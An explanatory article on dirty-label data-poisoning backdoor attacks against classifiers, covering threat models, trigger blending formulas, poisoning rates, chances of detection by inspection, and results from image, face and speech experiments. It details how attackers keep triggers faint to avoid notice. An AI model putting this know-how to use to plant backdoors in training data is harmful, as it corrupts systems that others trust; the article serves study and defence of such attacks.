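# Dirty-label poisoning attacks: threat models, triggers, and the choice of source and target classes

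## What is a dirty-label poisoning attack?

A dirty-label poisoning attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model by tampering with its training data. The attacker adds a distinctive mark, the *trigger*, to some training examples of one class and relabels them as another class. A model trained on this data, the *victim model*, handles ordinary inputs about as well as an unpoisoned one, but gives the answer the attacker chose when an input carries the trigger. This hidden response is the *backdoor*. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern laid over a photograph or a clap at the start of a recording.

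This line of work began with *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. At about the same time, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition in a similar way in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) still call the dirty-label setting the most widely adopted one for testing backdoors in neural networks.

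### Why a wrong label teaches something false

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. To build one by supervised learning, developers collect many pairs of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the word "dog". The model itself is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written $\theta$. Training looks for parameter values that make the model's predictions agree with the labels. A loss function $\ell$ measures, for each input $x_i$, how far the model's prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$ is from the label $y_i$. Over $n$ pairs, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

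$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, set out training in the same way.

That formula takes the correct answer from the label $y_i$ alone, whatever the photograph shows, so a picture of a dog labelled "cat" pushes the parameters towards classifying such a picture as a cat. It may push harder than a correctly labelled example does. Turner and colleagues point out that the usual training method, which makes many small corrections on random batches of data, gives more weight to examples the model currently gets wrong, and a mislabelled dog is likely to be one of those.

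A few randomly mislabelled dog images do little damage on their own, because thousands of correctly labelled ones outweigh them. But if all the mislabelled images contain the same trigger, here a sticker, and the other dog images don't, the model can fit both sets of labels by learning to classify dogs with the sticker as cats and all other dogs as dogs.

### The attack in three steps

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, studied the attack on a system that recognises short spoken commands. They describe it in three steps:

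1. The attacker takes some of the training examples of one class, the *source class*.
2. The attacker superimposes the trigger on each of them.
3. The attacker changes their labels to a different class, the *target class*.

Superimposing a trigger means placing it on top of an existing example, where it either replaces part of the example or mixes with it. In the main attack by Thebaud and colleagues, the trigger was a clap at 10% of its normal volume, placed at the start of the recording. The source class was a catch-all category of words, which stayed in the recording underneath the clap, and the target class was the command "left". After training, the victim model classified 99.75% of the source-class test recordings that contained the clap as "left".

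In symbols, let $D$ be the clean training set and let $T$ be the operation that adds the trigger. The attacker picks a subset $P$ of $D$ whose examples have true class $s$, and makes from it the poisoned set

$$Q = \{(T(x),\, t) : (x, s) \in P\}, \qquad t \neq s.$$

The attack is dirty-label because $t \neq s$. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the term the same way, requiring the assigned label to differ from the original. If the attacker uses several source classes, $s$ ranges over all of them and nothing else changes.

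Researchers combine $Q$ with $D$ in different ways. Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues add the poisoned examples to the clean ones, so the victim trains on $D \cup Q$. Corallo and colleagues replace the originals, which gives $(D \setminus P) \cup Q$. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, keep the originals but remove an equal number of genuine target-class images, so that every class stays the same size. The choice matters because, when the originals stay in, the model trains on the same dog image twice, once plain with the label "dog" and once with a sticker and the label "cat", and only the sticker distinguishes the two.

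The vocabulary also varies between papers. Chen and colleagues call the trigger the "backdoor key", and Truong and colleagues call the target class the "poison-class". Many authors write "trojan" for backdoor.

### Two aims and two measures

The attacker wants the trigger to work, and wants the model to look normal the rest of the time. Researchers measure the first with the *attack success rate* and the second with *clean accuracy*. If $f$ is the victim model and $S$ is the set of source classes on which the attacker means the trigger to work, then

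$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \in S\right], \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[f(x) = y\right],$$

both on test inputs that played no part in training.

The choice of $S$ depends on the kind of backdoor. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, distinguish source-specific backdoors, which work only on inputs from chosen classes, from source-agnostic ones, which work on inputs from any class. Thebaud and colleagues therefore count only their one source class, while Turner and colleagues count every class except the target. The formula in a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, averages over the whole test set, including the target class. Success rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator. Under the survey's formula, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score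 10% on a test set of ten equal classes, because it would still correctly assign the target-class images to the target class when the trigger is added.

Accuracy figures need similar care. Thebaud and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 94.56% for the unattacked system to 86.91% under attack, but they measured the second figure on a test set in which every source-class recording, about a twelfth (8.3%) of the total, carried the clap. The backdoor could account for the whole drop by causing the model to misclassify those recordings, so the drop isn't evidence that the model got worse on clean speech.

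Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard, does not catch the attack because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. Using a larger clean test set does not help. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits, with all 90 combinations of one source digit and one different target digit. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an ordinary network, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Truong and colleagues trained 180 image classifiers with different triggers, target classes and network designs, and found that the choice of trigger greatly affected attack success but had very little effect on model accuracy.

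The attacker aims to keep clean accuracy unchanged but does not always succeed. In the street-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Someone who checked each class separately might well have noticed that drop, but could not have told from the numbers that a backdoor caused it.

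### Counting the poison

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 photographs in ten equal classes. An attacker takes 500 of the 5,000 dogs, puts a small trigger on each and relabels them "cat", without keeping the originals. The set now has 4,500 images with the label "dog" and 5,500 with the label "cat". The 500 poisoned images make up:

- 1% of the training set (500 of 50,000),
- 10% of the source class (500 of 5,000 dogs),
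- 9.1% of the images now labelled "cat" (500 of 5,500).

All three figures describe the same attack. The way the attacker combines poisoned and clean data shifts them a little further:

| What happens to the clean images | Share of training set | Share relative to the original 5,000 dogs | Share of images labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 original dogs go | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| All clean images stay | 0.99% | 10% | 9.1% |
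| 500 genuine cats go | 1% | 10% | 10% |

Here, *poisoning rate* means the poisoned share of the whole training set. Papers define the term differently. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) uses "poisoning ratio" for the share of the whole set and "class poisoning ratio" for the share within one class. Truong and colleagues define "poison-rate" as a share of the target class, so a poison-rate of 10% on their five-class set of flower photographs is between 1.7% and 2.5% of all the images. Turner and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, describing 75 poisoned images as 1.5% of a class in the main experiments and as 0.15% of the data in an appendix.

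The speech attack shows how widely these percentages can differ. Thebaud and colleagues describe it as poisoning 10% of the source class, which contains 53,534 of the 85,511 training recordings. That is roughly 5,400 poisoned recordings, or 6.3% of the training set. The target class "left" had only 3,577 genuine recordings, so after the attack about 60% of the recordings labelled "left" contained a different word and a clap. A reader who took the 10% for a share of the target class would badly misjudge the training data. Reporting the number of poisoned examples together with the class sizes is safer than reporting any single percentage.

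### Other kinds of tampering

*Label flipping* changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. In its simplest form, the wrong labels are assigned at random, so the mislabelled examples share no feature for the model to learn. This usually makes the model worse without giving the attacker control over it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared random flipping with a backdoor attack on small images of digits and clothing, using three simple classifiers and poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The backdoor attack added a white square of three by three pixels to a corner of each poisoned image and changed the label to a fixed target class. Random flipping reduced clean accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. The backdoor reduced it by less than one point in 16 of 18 runs and by 3.3 points at worst, with attack success rates between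 96.7% and 100%.

But almost all of the contrast in clean accuracy comes from two of the three classifiers. The third, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), lost less than one point even with a fifth of its labels wrong. So for at least some kinds of model, steady accuracy on clean data is weak evidence against label flipping too.

The attacker does not always add the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a backdoor planted with false labels alone on unaltered images, so the trigger has to be something the images already contain. This is not dirty-label poisoning as defined here, which changes both input and label, but it means that a search for altered images can find nothing even when a backdoor is present.

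In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker alters inputs but leaves every label correct. In the example above, the attacker would put the trigger on 500 genuine cats and leave them labelled "cat", then later show the model a dog with the same trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) notes that a dirty-label example no longer matches its label, which may arouse suspicion in anyone who inspects it. Avoiding this mismatch makes clean-label attacks easier to conceal, but they take more effort because a model can recognise a genuine cat without the trigger.

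In an *evasion* attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to the finished model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model. An evasion attacker has to find a weakness that already exists, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the trigger in advance and uses the victim's own training to create the weakness. However, the backdoor attacker has to act twice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data. The attacker in the example must get 500 images of stickered dogs into the training set and later get the sticker onto a dog that the finished model will classify.

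## What must the attacker be able to do?

Whoever maintains a training set can easily add 500 relabelled dog images to it, but almost anyone else would find this hard. Security researchers describe their assumptions about an attacker in a *threat model*, which states what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. It should also state what the victim checks before trusting the trained model. Four threat models recur in work on dirty-label poisoning and closely related attacks, and a result obtained under one may not hold under the others.

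### An outsourced trainer

Gu and colleagues start from a user who lacks the computing power to train a network. The user decides on the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and the functions that connect them) and sends the description to a trainer, who returns the trained parameters $\theta'$. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer and accepts the model only if its accuracy $A$ on a held-out validation set reaches a target $a^*$:

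$$A(f_{\theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*.$$

The target may come from the user's experience, from a simpler model that the user trained in-house, or from the contract with the trainer.

A dishonest trainer may do anything that gets past this test, including adding poisoned examples, changing settings such as the learning rate, and writing parameter values by hand. But the trainer never sees the validation set and can't alter the architecture. This last limit rules out the most obvious backdoor, a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first one's output. The trainer has to make one network of the user's design both classify ordinary inputs and respond to the trigger, which Gu and colleagues did with poisoned data.

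In this threat model, the poisoned examples only need to exist on the trainer's machines, so a user who inspects the original data will find nothing wrong. The accuracy test is weak protection because a backdoor can leave accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged.

Gu and colleagues also consider a user who downloads a trained model and retrains it for a new task. They planted a backdoor in a network for US traffic signs, then retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. The trigger still lowered the new network's accuracy by 25% on average, although the attacker had no control over the Swedish data. This is a weaker result than making the network give an answer the attacker chose.

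### An insider who adds a few examples

Chen and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can only add a small number of labelled examples to the training set. This attacker does not know the model's architecture, its parameters or any of the genuine training examples. In their example, the attacker is a dishonest member of a company's data-collection team, or an intruder who has compromised one, and the model is a face-recognition system that decides who may enter a building.

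To simulate an attacker who hasn't seen the training data, one study divided about 600,000 images of 1,283 people into separate sets for training, making poisoned examples and testing. The attacker needed more poisoned examples for a more general backdoor. When the trigger was one particular photograph, five slightly noisy copies labeled with the wrong name gave a 100% attack success rate in all ten runs, but that backdoor works for only one face. When the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, which works on other people's faces, the attack needed 57 examples to reach about 90% success.

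Chen and colleagues then tried two checks that a victim might run. Counting the images under each name didn't help because the genuine counts were already very uneven. Deleting the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. Neither check compares a face with the name attached to it, so a victim who does might still find the poisoned images.

The insider need not be an employee. The *Data Poisoning Primer* from INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, lists contractors, outsourced labelling operations and compromised vendors among the ways an attacker can gain access.

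### An annotator who controls only the labels

Many companies collect their own images and pay outsiders to label them, so an outside annotator can change the labels but not the images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is enough for dirty-label poisoning, even if the attacker can change only a limited share of the labels and knows nothing about the victim's model. The attacker picks a simple feature that some training images already have and gives all of those images the target label. The paper illustrates this with a set in which every photograph taken on a cloudy day has the same false label. The feature it actually uses is a weighted sum of pixel values in one corner of the image, with a threshold set so that exactly the permitted share of images exceeds it.

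*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) removed the need for a feature that the images already contain. The attacker chooses in advance a trigger that appears in none of the victim's training images. Using a method called FLIP, the attacker first trains their own model on ordinary dirty-label data and records how its parameters change. They then search for false labels that, when attached to clean images, would push a model's parameters in nearly the same directions.

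In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, using FLIP to change 1,000 labels (2%) gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 90.7%. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. With a trigger of three altered pixels, even 1,500 false labels gave a success rate of only 29.9%, so an attacker who controls only labels can't count on every trigger working.

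This attacker also needs to know more than the insider in the face-recognition study. In their main experiments, Jha and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training images, the network design and the training settings. They report that the attack still works when the attacker knows less, but the attacker must have images to train on.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, describe a defender whose labels may be false. The defender sees the images and labels but has no trusted subset to compare them with, doesn't know the trigger or the classes involved, and has no warning that an attack took place. The defender may delete suspicious examples once, before training.

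### A fixed share of one class

In many experiments, researchers poison a fixed share of one source class without describing a particular attacker. Thebaud and colleagues, for example, altered 10% of the source class in their speech attack. Jha and colleagues went further when training the attacker's own model, adding a triggered and relabelled copy of each of the 5,000 images in the source class.

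Such a setting makes experiments easy to compare, but it doesn't specify how the attacker got access to the data. The attacker must know the true class of each example to select the right ones. If the poisoned examples replace the originals, the attacker must also be able to overwrite stored records, which the insider who only adds examples cannot do. A high success rate in this setting is good evidence that a model can learn the trigger, but not that an outsider could have planted it.

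*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares published attacks with the answers of 271 people who work with AI in industry. It finds that the threat model for backdoors applies in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. In the paper's hypothetical example, an attacker can access 1% of a company's data, less than most published attacks require.

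This criticism applies to the speech attack, which poisons 6.3% of its training set, but not to the sunglasses attack, which poisons 57 of about 600,000 examples, or less than 0.01%. The survey also provides more information about access by outsiders than about dishonest employees, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real exposure may be larger than public access suggests.

| Threat model | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows | What the victim checks |
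|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced trainer ‒ Gu and colleagues | Training data, labels, settings and parameters, but not the architecture | Everything about the training, but not the validation set | Accuracy on held-out clean data |
| Insider or data supplier ‒ Chen and colleagues | Adds a few labelled examples | Neither the model nor the genuine training data | No fixed check; label counts and a simple outlier test both failed |
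| Annotator ‒ Jha and colleagues, Dey and Islam | Labels only | The training images, and in some experiments the model design | Images against labels, without trusted data |
| Fixed share of one class | Inputs and labels of the chosen examples | The true class of each example | Usually nothing, unless the experiment tests a defence |

### Getting the trigger in front of the model

After training, the attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input, and the access that allowed the poisoning may not be enough to do this. In their survey, Grosse and colleagues ask about access to training data and access to model inputs separately, because a company may expose one to outsiders but not the other.

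A physical trigger makes this second step easier. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing real sunglasses and then reading glasses. Anyone who knew the trigger could wear the same pair, so the person in front of the camera could be an accomplice who had never touched the training data.

The physical attack was less reliable than the digital one, though. Training on images with digitally added glasses was not enough, so the attacker also had to add real photographs of people wearing the glasses. With 40 poisoned examples, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned examples. The reading glasses did worse, but with 80 poisoned examples they worked from at least one angle for each person, which may be enough for an attacker who can turn their head and try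 again.

A trigger made of small pixel changes across a whole image is much harder to use through a camera. It suits a system that accepts uploaded files, where the attacker can edit the image first. The feature in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* is a partial exception to the need for a second step, because some ordinary images already have it and set off the backdoor by themselves. The attacker doesn't control when that happens.

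### Wouldn't someone notice the wrong labels?

Anyone who inspects a poisoned example should notice that its label doesn't match the image. An outsourced trainer can avoid this inspection because the victim never has to see the poisoned data. For other attackers, the risk of detection depends on how many examples someone inspects and how they interpret the labeling errors they find.

If a share $p$ of the training set is poisoned and someone inspects $m$ examples at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is approximately

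$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

If 57 of 600,000 images are poisoned sunglasses images, inspecting 1,000 images at random gives about a 9% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 31,500 images. This fits INSS's judgement that human reviewers are unlikely to notice subtle changes when poisoned examples make up 0.01% of a dataset or less.

The average person in that dataset has about 470 images, so 57 mislabelled images would make up roughly a tenth of the target person's folder. If an inspector sorted the images by label and knew who the target was, checking 30 images from that folder would almost certainly turn up a mislabelled one. An inspector who doesn't know which of the 1,283 people is the target would have to check 30 images from every folder, which comes to more than 38,000. The inspector would also have to recognise that the face behind the sunglasses belongs to someone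 else, which is harder than telling a dog from a cat.

The objection is much stronger when there are few classes and more poison. In the earlier example of 500 stickered dogs, a random sample of 20 images labelled "cat" has an 85% chance of containing at least one of them. In one of the label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 that Dey and Islam studied, 1,499 images, nearly all of them dogs, were mislabelled "cat", so about 23% of the images with that label were wrong. Checking 20 images from each of the ten classes, 200 in all, would almost certainly expose the attack, so an attack of this size succeeds only if nobody inspects the labels.

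Someone who finds a wrong label may still not suspect an attack, because ordinary datasets contain wrong labels too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets, with about 6% wrong in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and about 0.5% in CIFAR-10. If the training labels are about as reliable, 3% of false labels would be hard to tell from ordinary error in ImageNet by their number alone, but would stand out in CIFAR-10. Their pattern could reveal the attack in either dataset, because accidentally mislabeled images don't all contain the same sticker and seldom all have the same wrong label.

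Software can compare every image with its label, which no person could do for a large set. Dey and Islam used a public image model that had not been trained on the dataset's labels to measure how well each image fitted its class. When the attack relabelled trucks as deer, deleting 2,981 suspicious images and retraining reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. When it relabelled dogs as cats, deleting 2,728 images only reduced the rate from 94.7% to 24.3%, partly because some dogs resembled cats by the model's measure. For 265 of the dog photographs, at least half of the most similar images were cats, while no truck photograph had that many deer among its most similar images. The objection is therefore weakest where the two classes resemble each other.

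Automatic labelling can help the victim or the attacker. If the victim collects images from outsiders but labels them with software it trusts, a dirty-label attack fails because the stickered dog gets the label "dog". If an outside model supplies the labels, that model's provider takes the annotator's place, and perhaps no person ever compares an image with its label. Jha and colleagues tested this arrangement. They had a model with an ordinary backdoor label clean images, then trained a second model on those labels. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on the first model but only 0.2% of the time on the second. A version of FLIP designed for the purpose did plant a backdoor in the second model.

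### Where the NIST taxonomy puts label control

The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) treats control over labels separately from control over training data. It lists six capabilities that an attacker may have: control of the training data, the model, the test data, or the source code; access to the model's answers; and a "label limit". The last is a restriction under which the attacker can change training inputs but not their labels, which gives clean-label poisoning. Dirty-label poisoning needs control over training and test data with no label limit.

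An outsourced trainer falls under source code control, which NIST notes can also let an attacker plant a backdoor, particularly when the victim outsources training. None of the six capabilities describes an annotator, who controls labels but not inputs. A label limit is the reverse, since it describes an attacker who cannot control labels. NIST does discuss label flipping, but as a way to make a model worse in general or to change its answers on a few chosen inputs.

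NIST considers the clean-label assumption more realistic, although clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared service but antivirus software or another outside method decides the label. This argument is sound for systems that label what they receive, but weaker where a company buys labeled examples or pays someone else to write them.

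### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

None of the real poisoning incidents that NIST describes is a dirty-label backdoor. NIST says that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, and it gives three cases:

- In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through their conversations with it, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.
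- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service to mislead its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through.
- Someone submitted many similar versions of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that ransomware.

The VirusTotal case comes closest, because wrongly classified examples entered a collection that others rely on. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that someone used a tool to turn the original file into many variants. Some of these no longer ran but were still labelled as the same ransomware family. However, the submitter supplied only the files, the service labelled them, and neither account mentions a hidden trigger.

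All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so the attackers could see them at work before poisoning them. The insider in the face-recognition study has to act earlier and without that knowledge, which may be one reason no such case appears on the list. Another may be that nobody noticed one. The Tay and Gmail attacks were conspicuous, but a working backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses it, and even then the effect may look like a single ordinary error. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

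## How is a trigger superimposed on an example?

A digital image is a grid of numbers and a digital recording is a list of them, so the operation $T$ adds a trigger by changing some of those numbers according to a rule. The rule affects how visible or audible the trigger is, and whether it still works after a camera or a file conversion alters it.

### Overwriting and mixing pixels

Let $x_{ij}$ be the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and let $k_{ij}$ be the brightness of the trigger at the same place. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel, and each is treated the same way. The simplest operation is *replacement*, which changes $x_{ij}$ to $k_{ij}$ wherever the patch lies and leaves the other pixels unchanged. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues placed either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the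 bottom right corner. The images were 28 by 28 pixels, so one pixel was about 0.13% of the image.

*Blending* mixes the trigger with the whole image, like a faint transparency laid over a photograph. Chen and colleagues use the formula

$$x' = a\,k + (1-a)\,x,$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the trigger. If a pixel has brightness 100, the trigger has brightness 250 at that point and $a$ is 0.2, the new brightness is $0.2 \times 250 + 0.8 \times 100 = 130$.

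Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives $x' - x = a(k - x)$, so the change depends on the original image as well as the trigger. The pixel above gains 30, but a pixel with brightness 240 would gain only 2. The same overlay can therefore be obvious on a dark photograph and almost invisible on a bright one. At $a = 1$, the result is the trigger image alone. Chen and colleagues gave this image to their poisoned face-recognition models, which always classified it as the target person.

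Some triggers, such as a pair of glasses added to a face, have an irregular outline. *Masked blending* changes only the pixels inside a mask with that outline. The attacker can make the glasses opaque or faint.

One formula covers all of these operations. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, give every pixel its own strength $\alpha_{ij}$:

$$x'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,k_{ij} + (1-\alpha_{ij})\,x_{ij}.$$

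| Operation | Strength $\alpha_{ij}$ | Result for $x = 100$, $k = 250$ |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement (a patch or opaque glasses) | 1 inside the patch or outline, 0 elsewhere | 250 inside, 100 elsewhere |
| Blending at $a = 0.2$ | 0.2 everywhere | 130 |
| Masked blending at $a = 0.2$ | 0.2 inside the outline, 0 elsewhere | 130 inside, 100 elsewhere |

### Adding a sound

Sounds do not need to overwrite each other, because two of them can occupy the same moment. The attacker adds the trigger's waveform to the recording and leaves the speech at full volume:

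$$x'_n = x_n + v\,k_{n - n_0}.$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$th number in the recording, $k$ is the trigger's waveform, $v$ scales its volume and $n_0$ is the point where the trigger starts. In the main attack by Thebaud and colleagues, $k$ is a clap, $v$ is 0.1 and $n_0$ is the beginning of the recording.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing attacks and defences, lets users make the same choices through settings. In its tutorial *Creating Audio Trigger Poison Samples with ART*, the default trigger is a 440-hertz tone lasting a tenth of a second, with $v = 0.1$. Users can change its length, volume and starting point, have the software pick a random starting point for each recording, or substitute another sound, such as a cough.

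Volume is easy to misread because researchers state it in two different ways. Multiplying a waveform by 0.1 lowers its level by 20 decibels (dB), since $20 \log_{10} 0.1 = -20$. That compares the quiet clap with the original clap, and the speech doesn't enter into it. A *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the speech with the trigger. If $r_{\text{speech}}$ and $r_{\text{clap}}$ are the average amplitudes of the speech and the original clap (strictly, the root mean squares), then

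$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{r_{\text{speech}}}{v\, r_{\text{clap}}}.$$

With $v = 0.1$, the ratio is 20 dB only if the original clap was as loud as the speech. If the clap was twice as loud, the ratio is 14 dB, and if it was half as loud, 26 dB. The same clap also gives different ratios in different recordings, because some people speak more quietly than others. If the clap fills a tenth of the recording, averaging its power over the whole recording instead of over the clap alone raises the ratio by 10 dB.

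In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) add a short car horn to spoken commands as the trigger and give its loudness as a signal-to-noise ratio. They tested ratios from 20 to 50 dB, with higher ratios meaning a quieter horn. Their 20 dB can't be compared directly with the 10% clap of Thebaud and colleagues, who report the scaling but not how loud the clap was relative to the speech.

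### How large should the trigger be?

A larger trigger is usually easier for a model to learn, but also easier for a person to notice. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, tested dirty-label attacks on four kinds of image network, using patches of three sizes in five positions and three colours. They found that trigger size influenced the attack more than the poisoning rate did. All their networks were pretrained on other images, so the finding may not hold for networks trained from scratch. In the earlier patch attacks they reviewed, triggers ranged from a single pixel to a quarter of the image.

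Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with digital glasses. Medium-sized purple sunglasses worked on more than 90% of test images, while large black-framed reading glasses worked on only 7.25% with the same number of poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes, but the two pairs also differ in colour and shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. With about ten times as many poisoned examples, every pair they tried worked on more than 90% of test images.

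### Why use a different strength in training?

Someone may inspect the training data, so the attacker has a reason to keep the trigger faint there. When the attacker later uses the backdoor, there may be nobody inspecting the input, or the model may answer before anyone does. Chen and colleagues therefore allow different trigger strengths for training and use, $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{use}}$, with $a_{\text{use}}$ usually higher.

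One test used a cartoon of Hello Kitty as the trigger, blended into the training images at a strength of 0.02. The backdoor then worked on 37% of test images when the cartoon was blended in at 0.1, and on 83% at 0.2. Another test used a pattern of random pixels, blended into the training images at 0.2. That backdoor worked on 54% of test images at the same strength and on 97% at 0.5. The random pattern needed more strength than the cartoon, but it was still hard to notice at 0.2, while Hello Kitty was clearly visible as a watermark at that strength.

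A backdoor tends to fail when the trigger is weaker at test time than it was in training. Li and colleagues trained networks with a small black and grey square as the trigger, then changed the brightness of its grey pixels in the test images. Darkening them, which brought them closer to the black ones, sharply reduced the attack success rate, while brightening them had no effect. Li Xinyuan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with sound, although in a clean-label attack. After training with a car horn at 30 dB as the trigger, the backdoor worked 99.5% of the time with a louder horn at 20 dB, but only 32.4% of the time with a quieter one at 40 dB.

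Making the trigger stronger at use can't make up for the model never having learned it. When Li Xinyuan and colleagues trained with the horn at 40 dB, even the 20 dB horn worked only 5.9% of the time. An attacker who needs a faint trigger at use also has a reason to train with a faint one. In the random-pattern experiments, when the pattern had a strength of 0.1 in the test images, the backdoor always worked better in models trained at 0.1 than in models trained at 0.2, with best results of 45% and 14% respectively. The best training strength therefore depends on how the attacker plans to use the backdoor, as well as on who might see the data.

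### Should the trigger stay in one place?

Putting the trigger in the same place in every image gives the model a consistent pattern to learn, and the attacker can choose a place where clean images contain nothing similar. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in all their clean digit images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

The drawback is that the model may learn the trigger's position along with its pattern. Li and colleagues put a three-by-three square in the corner of small photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained two kinds of network on them. The backdoor worked every time if the square was in the same position in the test image. Moving it by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, reduced the success rate to below 50%. Flipping each test image before classification, which moves the square to another corner, reduced it to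 about 1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

A defender can try to disable a trigger by flipping images, even without knowing what the trigger is, but an attacker can prepare for this. Li and colleagues applied random changes, such as flips and changes of scale, to the poisoned images before training, so that the trigger appeared in varied places and sizes. The resulting backdoors still worked after the same changes at test time. Flipping may therefore stop one attack but not protect against an attacker who expects it.

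A varied trigger can be harder to learn. When Li Xinyuan and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the eligible recordings in the clean-label speech attack, the horn worked 99.7% of the time if it was always at the start, but only 6.0% of the time if its position varied at random. With a tenth poisoned, however, the horn worked 94.7% of the time at random positions. More poison would not normally make an attack so much weaker, and this attack's success also varied between repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much varying the position weakens the attack.

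### Stickers on traffic signs

A physical trigger is an object in front of the camera, so the attacker can't control its exact pixels. Its size in the image changes with distance, its shape with the viewing angle, and its colour with the light. The traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues was an early test of whether a real sticker would activate a backdoor made with digital ones.

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. The dataset included a bounding box, or rectangle, around every sign. They used it to find the sign and scale the sticker in proportion, so a distant sign received a small sticker. They had no record of each sign's angle, so they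 couldn't tilt the sticker to match.

They relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained one network for each trigger:

| Trigger | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
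| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The flower worked almost as well as the bomb without lowering average accuracy. But there was only one network per trigger, so the difference could be due to chance in training rather than to the picture.

A sticker also hides part of the sign, which could cause mistakes without any backdoor. Gu and colleagues found that the ordinary network correctly identified 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it misread fewer than 19% of them. The backdoored network read 90.3% of them specifically as speed-limit signs, far more than covering part of the sign can explain.

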